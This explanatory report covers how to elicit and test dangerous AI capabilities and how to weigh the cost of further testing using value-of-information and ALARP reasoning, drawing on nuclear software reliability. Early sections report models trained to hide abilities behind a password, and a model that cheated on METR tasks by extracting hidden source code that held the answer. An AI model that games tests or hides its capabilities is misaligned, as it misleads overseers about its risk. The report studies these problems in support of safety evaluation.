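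In this experiment, training therefore revealed much more than trying again. But the model was weak to begin with, and a leading model that already solves most of the exercises could not improve fourfold. Researchers have also trained models to hide an ability unless given a password, and *The Elicitation Game* reports that fine-tuning was the best way to recover the hidden ability.

Whether a developer needs to fine-tune a model depends partly on who else could fine-tune it. METR (2024) thought it mattered whether the developer published the model, whether a thief might steal it and whether the developer's own staff could modify it. Users who could reach a model only through a website would have to rely on prompts and tools, and METR warned that it was hard to put an upper limit on what those could achieve.

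### Expert testers

In expert red-teaming, specialists in fields such as virology or computer security try to make a model do something dangerous. There are few public figures on how much they find per day of work, so it is hard to say when another week would stop being worthwhile. There is better evidence on what skilled people add when they run automated tests and check the results.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff first adjust the scaffold on a small group of tasks, then launch about 1,000 runs, six for each task in a separate test set. They look for faults, and several people review any run in which the model may have cheated. In theory the runs take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

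Checking failed runs can change the measured result. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, its staff read many failed runs from an earlier version and identified seven problematic tasks. Excluding these tasks raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. Increasing the token budget from 5 million to 32 million per attempt, the highest METR had used at that point, improved the model's performance only modestly.

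In June, METR (2026) had a much larger problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, but more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. More runs on the same tasks would have helped little, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR needed longer tasks and better ways to prevent cheating.

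### A trial with 153 novices

Software tests can't show whether a person could carry out a model's advice. Bengio and colleagues note that thorough studies of how AI affects real weapons development are rare and expensive, and that law and ethics restrict what researchers can do.

The largest public trial on novices in a biology laboratory used harmless substitutes for the dangerous work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, had the internet and the leading models of the time, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

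Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The groups did not differ significantly on this measure or on any single task, although 69% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

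So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. The result is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to one of its organisers in a post for METR (2026). That isn't extraordinary for the field, since one well-known set of biology test questions cost an estimated $400,000 and a second set $2.9 million. The organiser considered the need for skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap.

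The result is weak evidence about current models. Every model in the trial is now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warned against using their findings as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants also didn't use the models as fully as they could have. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. The heaviest user consumed 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, less than 3% of what AISI allows for a single attempt at a hacking task. More practised users with newer models might do considerably better.

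But the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. A real attacker would have to find the equipment and materials and put all the steps together.

A computer-based study gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison. But models working alone often did better still, so the novices left some of the models' ability unused. A developer choosing between the two kinds of test would have to decide whether to measure a model's knowledge or what an untrained person can do with it.

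### Do published evaluations try hard enough?

Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about one test set-up if it omits how the testers elicited those abilities. Developers' published promises often leave out the same details. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a fairly good 75% for matching its elicitation to the efforts of likely attackers, but the graders still wanted to know what resources the developer assumed those attackers had and how much computing power it used for fine-tuning.

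An outside evaluator can't fully solve this problem, because it may not know which methods the developer has kept to itself. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR hadn't independently verified this.

Evaluators sometimes have a reason to test below a model's limits. AISI acknowledges that its 2.5-million-token cap and simple scaffold understate what models can do. It keeps them because without the cap the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon, and because the cap makes models easier to compare. This approach is reasonable for tracking progress, but a developer shouldn't use a capped score to argue that a model is below a dangerous-capability threshold.

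The measurements are also noisy. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR's uncertainty ranges for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. If the measurements can't separate those two models, they could also miss a modest gain from better elicitation. METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex is therefore good evidence against a huge difference, but weak evidence that there is none.

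The organiser who wrote about the biology trial sympathised with developers' lack of time. Developers typically have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The organiser proposed separate trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for each release in between. This would work only if a developer could tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do once it has published a model's weights. A court might also be unimpressed by a deadline the developer had set for itself.

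Tests can also overstate danger when their tasks are easier than real work. METR has found that models generally do worse in messy real settings than on its software tasks. Some could solve hour-long coding problems but made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. The biology trial is also evidence that tests can overstate danger, at least for novices. But nobody knows whether this overstatement is as large as the understatement caused by weak elicitation, so a developer can't assume that the two cancel out.

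### Predicting the next round

A developer can use the runs it already has to make a reasonable estimate of what more computing time would reveal. The log of a 50-million-token run also records what the model had achieved by 10 or 25 million tokens, so one set of runs is enough to plot performance against tokens used, up to 50 million.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how quickly scores were still rising at the end of the token budget. They subtracted the score at half the budget from the score at the full budget and divided the difference by log<sub>10</sub> 2 (about 0.3), which gives the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. For example, if a model solves 60% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 62% with 50 million, its rate of gain is about 6.6 points per tenfold increase, and another doubling should add about 2 points if the trend continues. They called the remaining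 growth weak only when the rate fell below 1 point per tenfold increase, or about 0.3 points per doubling.

The one task that matters may differ from the average, so the developer should also consider how long the dangerous task would take a person. AISI found that, very roughly, agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A developer worried about a week-long attack would therefore know in advance that 50 million tokens were probably too few. At the prices AISI paid, an attempt using a billion tokens would cost between $200 and $1,200. The relationship between task length and tokens is loose, and AISI has checked it only for hacking and software tasks. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

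Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost usually falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that won't succeed. AISI and Irregular recommend finding the budget where it is lowest to avoid overspending. That minimum is a useful estimate of the cheapest way to carry out an attack, but a determined attacker might pay more, so a safety test may need to continue past that budget.

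The results of a new kind of test are much harder to predict. Before the biology trial, specialists and experienced forecasters expected 27% of participants with AI and 12% of those without it to complete the core tasks. The actual rates were about 5% and 7%, so the forecasters overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help them. The result was still informative. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved noticeably closer together after they saw the outcome and one another's forecasts.

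## How can the cost of another test be weighed against what it might show?

Suppose another round of elicitation would cost £5 million and probably raise a model's hacking score by two points. The gross disproportion test can't compare those figures directly, because a score isn't a measure of harm. Decision theorists deal with this by calculating the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after a test result rather than before it. The method gives sensible answers when a developer would otherwise release a model unprotected. But if the law already requires safeguards, the same round of elicitation can give the developer a reason to leave them off.

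### What a result is worth

Raiffa and Schlaifer (2000), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, a book first published in 1961, applied the theory of probability and utility to practical sampling problems, such as how many items from a batch a factory should inspect. Ronald Howard developed the idea in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*. The first step is to find the decision with the lowest expected cost on present knowledge. The second is to find the best decision after each possible test result, and average the costs of those decisions according to how likely each result is. The value of information (VOI) is the difference between the two:

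VOI = min<sub>a</sub> E[C(a, s)] − E<sub>z</sub>[ min<sub>a</sub> E[C(a, s) | z] ]

Here *a* is the action, *s* is the true state of affairs, *C* is the resulting cost and *z* is the test result. E is an average weighted by probability, and min<sub>a</sub> is the lowest value any available action can achieve.

For example, a factory owner thinks there is a 10% chance that a hoist's cable is worn. A worn cable will snap and do £50,000 of damage, and a new one costs £8,000. Without an inspection, the owner would leave the cable alone, because the expected cost of £5,000 is less than the price of a new one. With a perfect inspection, the owner would buy a new cable only if the old one was worn, at an expected cost of £800. The inspection is therefore worth £4,200.

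No real inspection of that cable could be worth more than £4,200, because none could reveal more than perfect information would. *A Note on Information Value Theory for Experiments Defined in Extensive Form* (Ponssard, 1974) describes the value of information as the highest price a decision-maker should be willing to pay for an experiment. In one of its examples, an experiment is worth 25.25 and perfect information 70. The value of perfect information is usually easier to calculate than the value of a real test, and a test that costs more than this limit can't be worth buying on this measure.

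If the owner has already decided to replace the cable this week, the inspection is worth nothing. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021), a survey of methods for inspecting structures without damaging them, also concludes that an inspection system has value only if it changes what someone does. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI and recommends designing safety tests around the decisions they will inform.

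*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) argues that information about future dangerous abilities is very valuable, given how much money is going into AI, and that comparatively little is invested in finding it. This is plausible, but heavy spending on AI doesn't by itself make a particular test valuable. If a developer would release its model on the same day with the same safeguards whatever the test showed, the test would be useful only to somebody else, such as a regulator with the power to intervene.

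### A classifier for weld inspections

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) combines this method with the ALARP principle. Some of the researchers work at HSE, but the paper is research, not official guidance. Its example is an image classifier that could replace the people who examine X-ray images of welds. The classifier looks for cracks, porosity (small holes) and lack of penetration (weld metal missing from the joint).

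The classifier was right about 231 of 246 test images. In nine of its 15 mistakes, it passed a defective weld as sound.

Di Francesco and colleagues compared three strategies. In the first, a human inspector, assumed never to make a mistake, checked every image at £350 each. In the second, the classifier checked every image alone. In the third, the classifier checked every image first and sent the inspector only those that seemed to show cracking or lack of penetration, the more serious defects. Repairs cost between £500 and £3,000, but a missed defect could cause a leak or rupture costing far more.

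For a sound weld, the mixed strategy was cheapest, at an expected £44 per image compared with £93 for the classifier alone and £350 for the inspector. For every type of defect, the inspector was cheapest because missing a defect was so expensive. The best strategy therefore depends on what share of welds are sound. If the three defects are equally common, the mixed strategy is best when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound.

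They then calculated what it would be worth to know exactly how reliable the classifier was. This knowledge was worth nothing for sound welds and the most for welds with lack of penetration. For a project with 100 welds that all had this defect, it was worth £5,107, or about £51 a weld. Real tests would be worth at most this much, because they would leave some doubt.

More testing was worth most for lack of penetration, even though the classifier had recognised all 60 examples of it in the test. Sixty successes don't rule out a small error rate, and a small error rate was enough to make the inspector the cheaper choice. More testing might show that the rate was low enough to do without the inspector. The £5,107 is the expected saving from sometimes not needing an inspector, after allowing for the failures that the classifier would miss. It can't come from preventing accidents, because the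 inspector whom the classifier would replace was assumed to be perfect.

Di Francesco and colleagues treat the risk from a classifier as ALARP once further verification would cost more than its benefits. This uses the stopping point of ordinary cost-benefit analysis rather than that of the gross disproportion test. However, there is no good reason to apply a disproportion factor of 3 and raise the ceiling to £15,321, because the benefit being multiplied would be a saving on inspectors' fees, and a firm's savings only reduce the net cost of a measure.

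### A model with a 1% chance of being dangerous

An invented example shows how the method might work for an AI developer. There is a 1% chance that a new model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. If it has, releasing it without safeguards would cause an expected loss of £5 billion. The safeguards would cost £60 million and prevent 90% of that loss.

Releasing the model without safeguards has an expected cost of £50 million, which is 1% of £5 billion. Safeguards reduce the expected harm to £5 million but bring the total cost to £65 million. Based on expected cost alone, the developer should release the model without safeguards.

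Suppose a test would catch 60% of models that had crossed the threshold and never raise a false alarm. There is a 0.6% chance that the model is dangerous and the test catches it. The developer would then add the safeguards and face a cost of £560 million instead of £5 billion, which contributes about £3.4 million to the expected cost. There is a 0.4% chance that the model is dangerous and the test misses it, which contributes £20 million. The expected cost is therefore £23.4 million with the test and £50 million without it, so the test is worth £26.6 million. A perfect test would be worth £44.4 million.

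If a court multiplied the test's value by a disproportion factor of 3, the developer would have to run the test if it cost up to about £80 million. With a factor of 10, the limit would be about £266 million. Strictly, the factor should multiply only the harm averted, but applying it that way changes the limits by less than 2%.

Most real tests cost much less than this. On these figures, a trial that cost $1.9 million, as Hong and colleagues' biology study did, would need to detect only about 3% of dangerous models to pay for itself.

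The value of the test also depends on what else the developer can do. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) studies how a regulator changes the value of information by changing people's options. In its example, a doctor chooses between treatments for a bone that may be broken. If a new conservative treatment is the best choice while the doctor is unsure, some information becomes worthless, because a small change in the evidence no longer changes the treatment. Cheap safeguards have the same effect. If they cost less than about £18 million, the developer in the invented example should use them even after a clean result, so the test would be worth nothing.

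### When a clean test removes the safeguards

The limits of £80 million and £266 million are flawed because they apply the disproportion factor to the test but not to the safeguards. The safeguards cost £60 million and avert 90% of the £50 million expected harm, or £45 million, so they would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But at a factor of 3, the developer must pay up to £135 million for them, so they are compulsory before anyone runs the capability test. The expected harm from a lawful release is therefore £5 million.

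If the developer runs the test and it finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 1% to about 0.4%. The safeguards would then avert only about £18 million of expected harm. Three times that is £54 million, which is less than the safeguards cost, so they are no longer compulsory. They would still be compulsory if the chance were above 0.44%.

A developer that follows this reasoning will use the safeguards if the test finds something and leave them off if it doesn't. The expected harm is £3 million from the dangerous models that the test catches and £20 million from those it misses, a total of £23 million, compared with £5 million if the developer had never run the test. The developer avoids the £60 million bill 99.4% of the time and saves nearly £60 million on average, before paying for the test.

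| Disproportion factor | Safeguards compulsory before the test? | Compulsory after a clean test? | Expected harm without the test | Expected harm with the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (plain expected cost) | No | No | £50 million | £23 million |
| 3 | Yes | No | £5 million | £23 million |
| 10 | Yes | Yes | £5 million | £5 million |

At a factor of 10, the safeguards stay compulsory until the chance of danger falls below about 0.13%. This test can't bring the chance that low, so the safeguards would be required whatever it found. The test is therefore worth nothing unless a bad result would lead the developer to do something stronger, such as cancelling the release. The £266 million limit applied only to a developer that was already breaking the law by planning a release without the safeguards.

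Replacing the safeguards with a test may be justified, since it cuts the total expected cost from £65 million to £23.4 million, and the total still falls slightly if each pound of harm counts as three. But the developer gets the savings while other people bear the extra harm. A duty to reduce risk also can't sensibly require a test that raises the expected harm, and here the expected harm would be lower if the developer skipped the test and kept the safeguards.

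Developers do use tests this way. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stricter "ASL-3" protections, which cover misuse for weapons and theft of the model. It had not determined whether the model needed them, but adopted them as a precaution because it could not rule that out. It said it might remove or adjust them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) similarly suggests that a model willing to help with dangerous requests may still be safe to release if tests find that it lacks the ability. Relying on tests like this is reasonable if they are good, but in the invented example the test misses four dangerous models in ten.

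HSE's guidance would make it harder to drop the safeguards on such a narrow margin. After the clean test, the safeguards cost 3.3 times the harm they avert, only slightly above the disproportion factor of 3. HSE's checklist warns that the inputs to such a calculation may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless the developer has already used the most cautious values, a ratio that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than this uncertainty is not a compelling reason to reject a measure. To reach three times the disproportion factor, the developer would have to bring the chance that the model is dangerous below about 0.15%, which would take a test that caught about 85% of dangerous models.

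HSE's withdrawn procedure for major hazards also treated relaxing existing controls as exceptional. One example it gave of an exception was new evidence that a substance was far less toxic than people had thought. A clean result from a very good capability test might count as similar evidence, but one from a test that misses 40% of cases probably wouldn't.

In a related argument from the offshore industry, an operator whose fire pump has broken on an ageing platform might claim that repairing it would be grossly disproportionate because the platform will close soon. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014) calls this "reverse ALARP" and rejects it, since installing the pump in the first place shows that having one is good practice. The operator may go without the pump if the reason for it has gone, for example because the platform no longer holds anything that could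 burn. A clean capability test makes a hazard less likely but doesn't rule it out, so a developer that had protected its previous model would have trouble using this exception to release a similar one unguarded.

The same guidance recognises that a cheap measure may reduce the risk so far that a better, more expensive one is no longer reasonably practicable. In that case, it suggests considering how certain each measure is to work, and whether it prevents an accident or only limits the damage. Safeguards that remove 90% of the loss look more certain to work than a test that catches 60% of the dangerous models.

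If the developer dropped the safeguards, the disproportion factor would apply to the next test. Suppose a second test also caught 60% of dangerous models, and its misses were independent of the first test's. If the first test came back clean, the second would avert a further £10.9 million of expected harm, so at a factor of 3 the developer would have to run it at any price up to about £32 million. Running both tests would leave about £12 million of expected harm, still more than twice the expected harm with safeguards and no tests. In practice, the second test would probably avert less harm, because testers who use similar prompts and tools tend to miss the same things.

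### Which costs count

Running a test often costs much less than waiting for it. Suppose the test in the example costs £2 million to run but delays the release by a month, which costs the developer £30 million in lost profit. The total cost of £32 million is more than the test's plain value of £26.6 million. If the delay only postpones that profit by a month, it costs the developer just the interest, about £125,000 at 5% a year, and the test is clearly worth running.

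HSE's checklist for oil and gas distinguishes delayed production from lost production. Oil left in the ground while engineers work on a platform is still there afterwards, so the operator can't count it as lost. The operator can count interest on the delayed income and some running costs. If a plant's life is set by calendar time rather than operating time, production missed during the work is lost.

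An AI model is usually more like the second kind of plant. If its successor's release date is fixed, delaying the model's launch by a month permanently loses a month of income. But if the delay also pushes back the successor, much of the income may only be postponed. A developer that claimed a month's profit as the cost of a test would have to show which case applies.

Customers lost to a rival during the delay would also be a real cost to the developer, even though the rival would gain them. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports industry insiders saying that the race between AI companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but a delay probably does cost a developer more when its rivals don't wait too.

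Under HSE's checklist, a firm may count only its own costs, so what patients lose by waiting a month for a useful model doesn't count towards the sacrifice. The firm must also leave out "gold plating", meaning spending beyond what the measure needs. An AI developer should therefore be careful about costing its tests at the price customers pay for computing. That price would be fair only if the developer could otherwise have rented out the machines, or if it bought the computing from someone else at that price.

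If a firm's argument against a safety measure relies heavily on lost production, HSE expects the firm to show that better scheduling, such as doing the work during planned maintenance, wouldn't change the conclusion. A developer could similarly test earlier versions of a model while training continued, then run a shorter set of tests on the final version. If most of a month's delay came from starting the tests late, the developer would have difficulty attributing it to the tests themselves.

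annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes taking the decision about delay away from the developer. A legislature would set a minimum period, initially ten days and perhaps rising to 90, in which staff could use a new version of a model only for safety testing. Training could continue in the meantime. If every developer had to wait, each would lose fewer customers to rivals. It would also remove part of the calculation, because a test that fitted within the compulsory period would cause no extra delay. But a fixed period can be too long for a harmless model and too short for a dangerous one, even though the proposal exempts less capable models.

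### Who chooses the probabilities

The result in the example depends almost entirely on the 1% chance. The same is true of HSE's own example, in which an explosion at a chemical plant could kill 20 people and injure 240. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000, removing the danger for 25 years is worth £8,200, so even with a gross disproportion factor of 10, the company might have to spend no more than about £82,000. If the real chance is 1 in 10,000, it might have to spend £820,000.

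The value of a test behaves less simply, because a higher chance of danger can make the test less useful. On plain expected cost, the invented example gives these results:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best decision without a test | Value of the 60% test | Value of a perfect test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | Release unguarded | £2.7 million | £4.4 million |
| 1% | Release unguarded | £26.6 million | £44.4 million |
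| 3% | Add safeguards | £4.9 million | £58.2 million |
| 5% | Add safeguards | Nothing | £57 million |

The 60% test is worth most, about £35.5 million, when the chance is 1.33% and the two decisions have the same expected cost. At 5%, the developer should add the safeguards even after a clean result, so the test can't change the decision. If the developer always removes the safeguards after a clean test in that case, its expected cost will be about £32 million higher than if it had never tested.

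*Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments* (2019) found that better information slightly raised costs in a simulation of a deteriorating structure. The maintenance rule was to repair a component only when it appeared to be in the worst of several conditions. The average lifetime cost was 665.09 with imperfect inspections and 665.94 with perfect ones, a difference larger than the simulation's margin of error. More information can raise the average cost only when someone follows a poor rule instead of choosing the best action each time.

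At a factor of 3, a developer that puts the chance at 0.4% can leave off the safeguards without running any test. It can also exaggerate how many dangerous models its test would catch, which makes a clean result look more reassuring than it is. The developer benefits from being optimistic in both estimates. Since February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy has provided for published Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. Outsiders can examine the published estimates, although the company still makes them itself.

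HSE's withdrawn procedure called for "cautious best estimates" of risk and realistic costs. Slides for a meeting of pipeline operators (UKOPA, 2006) add that new situations usually need numbers. This is difficult for AI because the situation is new and reliable numbers are the hardest thing to get. In a British prosecution, section 40 would at least require the developer to defend its own figures.

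Another approach, set out in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026), is to use every probability that the evidence allows instead of a single one, and to calculate the lowest and highest values that a test could have. In the invented example, if the evidence allows any probability from 0.1% to 5%, the 60% test is worth between nothing and £35.5 million. A firm that reported only £26.6 million would be hiding most of that uncertainty.

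Iskandar's other calculation starts with a rule for acting under uncertainty and works out what the test is worth to someone who follows it. One rule ranks options by their worst expected outcome. Iskandar thinks it suits a regulator that wants a conclusion to hold for every probability the evidence allows, but warns that it can be too conservative if the range of probabilities is wide or includes extreme values. The choice of range would matter even more if the possible loss had no clear upper limit.

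For the range from 0.1% to 5%, that rule favours the safeguards, because the worst case is £250 million without them and £85 million with them. The 60% test is then worth nothing, because even with a disproportion factor of 1, a test would have to catch about 74% of dangerous models before a clean result could justify leaving the safeguards off.

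## What if testing cannot show that a hazard is absent?

A test that misses four in ten dangerous models can't prove that a model is safe. Even thousands of clean results in a row prove less than most people would expect, as engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear reactors have known since at least the early 1990s. British regulators accept reactor software anyway, because they also look at how carefully its makers built and checked it, and at what will protect the plant if it fails. An AI developer could make a similar argument, though its evidence would be weaker at almost every step.

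### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose that the software for shutting down a reactor in an emergency has a probability p of failing each time the reactor needs it. If the tests are independent of one another, the chance that the software passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Engineers who want 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p must run enough tests that software with a failure rate of p would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

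(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05

Ruling out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence takes at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) independent tests without a failure, or roughly 3/p when p is small. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 tests.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 50% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 70 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 700 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
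| 1 in 10,000 | 7,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 7 million | 30 million | 46 million |

ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for nuclear inspectors, gives the same figures of about 7,000 and 46,000 for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If the software fails a test, the engineers have to correct it and test the new version. They can't simply carry over the old count, because the repair may introduce a new fault. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make the software.

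Airliners have a much stricter target for their most critical systems, of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By the same formula, demonstrating that rate would take about three billion hours of failure-free running, or some 340,000 years. Running many copies at once doesn't help enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that, even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

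Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the common faults first. In one data set that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cited data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

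They then considered a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing. They concluded that someone with no prior opinion about it should give it an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours, but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million. A manufacturer's good record adds less confidence than it might seem to. If all ten of its earlier products met their targets and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will do so is 11 in 12, or about 92%.

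Computers have become much faster since then, so engineers can now simulate far more tests. In their retrospective article *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accepted that this had improved matters but pointed to other sources of doubt. Engineers still have to trust the equipment that runs the tests and the "oracle", the method of judging whether each result is right. If the oracle can't detect one kind of error, running more tests won't reveal it.

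### Why regulators accept the software anyway

ONR's guide deals with these limits partly by capping the reliability a firm may claim. With current techniques, a firm cannot justifiably claim that a single computer-based safety system fails less often than once in 10,000 demands (occasions when the plant needs the system to act), however many tests the system passes.

Even for that claim, testing is only part of the evidence. The firm must demonstrate "production excellence" by showing that it followed recognised standards from the first specification onwards, managed quality properly and tested every function. People independent of the supplier must then examine the finished software, preferably by different methods. These may include static analysis, which uses tools to look for faults in the code without running it, and thousands of statistical tests. If the independent team finds many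 faults, the firm must correct them, find out whether its production process let in other errors of the same kind, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

Sizewell B was the difficult early case. Its protection system monitors the reactor and shuts it down if conditions become dangerous, and the main part of that system runs on software. According to UK Parliament's *Sizewell B*, a 1991 ministerial statement, the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software operating until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. The inspectorate wanted excellent production, independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from prototype to finished product. Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*, described one of the checks, an analysis of the code after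 it was written. The station began generating electricity in 1995.

The protection system as a whole had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. Nobody could run the 30 million realistic tests needed to show this, so the safety case divided the requirement between two systems. The computer-based primary system had to fail no more than about once in 1,000 demands, and the secondary system no more than about once in 10,000. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10 million.

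That multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently. If one in ten of the primary system's failures also disabled the secondary, the combined rate would be 1 in 10,000, a thousand times worse. The argument therefore relied on the secondary system being simple hardware that was unlikely to share the software's faults. A second computer program would have been much less convincing because, as Littlewood and Strigini explained, even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, since some inputs are harder than others for every team. ONR still regards the independence of two complex computer-based systems as an open question, and expects a simple hardware backup where a plant needs a failure rate better than 1 in 10,000 and a failure could release large amounts of radioactive material.

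ONR's draft principles of July 2026 keep the emphasis on diversity. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* calls for at least two diverse and independent systems for shutting down a civil reactor. The draft also replaces the term "computer-based safety systems" with "programmable safety systems". ONR explains that a system can depend as heavily on programmable logic, such as chips configured for a particular task, as on ordinary software. The change makes little practical difference, because under the 2023 guide inspectors were already meant to treat such chips like software.

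### Does ALARP mean anything for software?

An ALARP argument normally compares the cost of a measure with the risk it removes, but this comparison is hard to make for software. Suppose a firm could pay a second team £500,000 to analyse the code of a reactor's shutdown system. The analysis would make the reactor safer only if the code has a serious fault and the team finds it. Nobody has good figures for how much such analysis lowers the failure rate, so the firm can't calculate whether the cost is grossly disproportionate.

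Engineers disagree about what to do when testing cannot show that a hazard is absent. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that some practitioners they respected opposed using probabilities for design faults at all. These practitioners considered the figures a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion, and wanted better methods of assurance without numbers. Littlewood and Strigini replied that anyone who prefers one method to another must think it will lead to fewer accidents, which is already a judgement about probability. Their argument seems right, but it doesn't provide the missing probabilities.

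Technical standards try to get round the problem by prescribing stricter methods for more critical software. The international standard IEC 61508 has four "safety integrity levels", each with its own recommended practices. Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that the standard's users still hadn't agreed what reliability those practices achieved. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge long-standing reservations about the levels, citing a 2001 paper by the software safety researcher John McDermid, *Software safety: where's the evidence?*. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at the strictest level, even though it also recognises that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

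ALARP is still useful for software because it makes firms justify what they leave out. ONR expects the safety case to explain why further measures, including checks as well as design changes, are not reasonably practicable. For example, a firm that can't obtain a supplier's source code for static analysis must show that it made reasonable efforts to get it and that no reasonably practicable alternative exists. This is some evidence that a British regulator would treat a further test much like a further safety measure, at least once a firm has done the basic work.

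Deciding how much checking is proportionate still takes judgement. Bishop (2025), in *Nuclear regulations in transition*, draws on more than 30 years of work on safety software to suggest that firms and regulators agree some ground rules in a joint research forum, away from the pressure of a particular project. One of the forum's current studies is about how to balance a supplier's evidence of good production against independent assessment. AI developers and AISI could usefully agree ground rules for elicitation in the same way.

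### Why the statistics don't carry over to AI

For statistical testing, ONR requires testers to choose tests at random from the situations the system will meet in service, in proportion to how often each arises. No test may affect another, and the system must be configured as it will be in use. Engineers can come close to meeting these conditions for a reactor because they know a good deal about how its temperature or pressure might change. Tests for dangerous capabilities don't fully meet any of these conditions.

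Suppose a model in a safety test failed all five attempts at each of the 71 hacking exercises in McFadyen and colleagues' suite. If the 355 attempts were independent, the developer could be 95% confident that the model's success rate was below 0.84%. But attempts at the same exercise are closely related, and counting each exercise once raises the limit to 4.1%. Even then, the figure applies only to exercises like those in the suite, which are not a random sample of what criminals will try. A criminal can choose an easier target and keep trying. If each attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

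An AI model's configuration also changes after release. Users constantly find new prompts and connect the model to new tools, so attackers may be using a much more capable system within a few months. A developer who runs 46,000 tests before release may still learn nothing about a scaffold invented months later. Reactor software, by contrast, runs on the equipment its makers tested it with, and nobody may alter it without a formal review.

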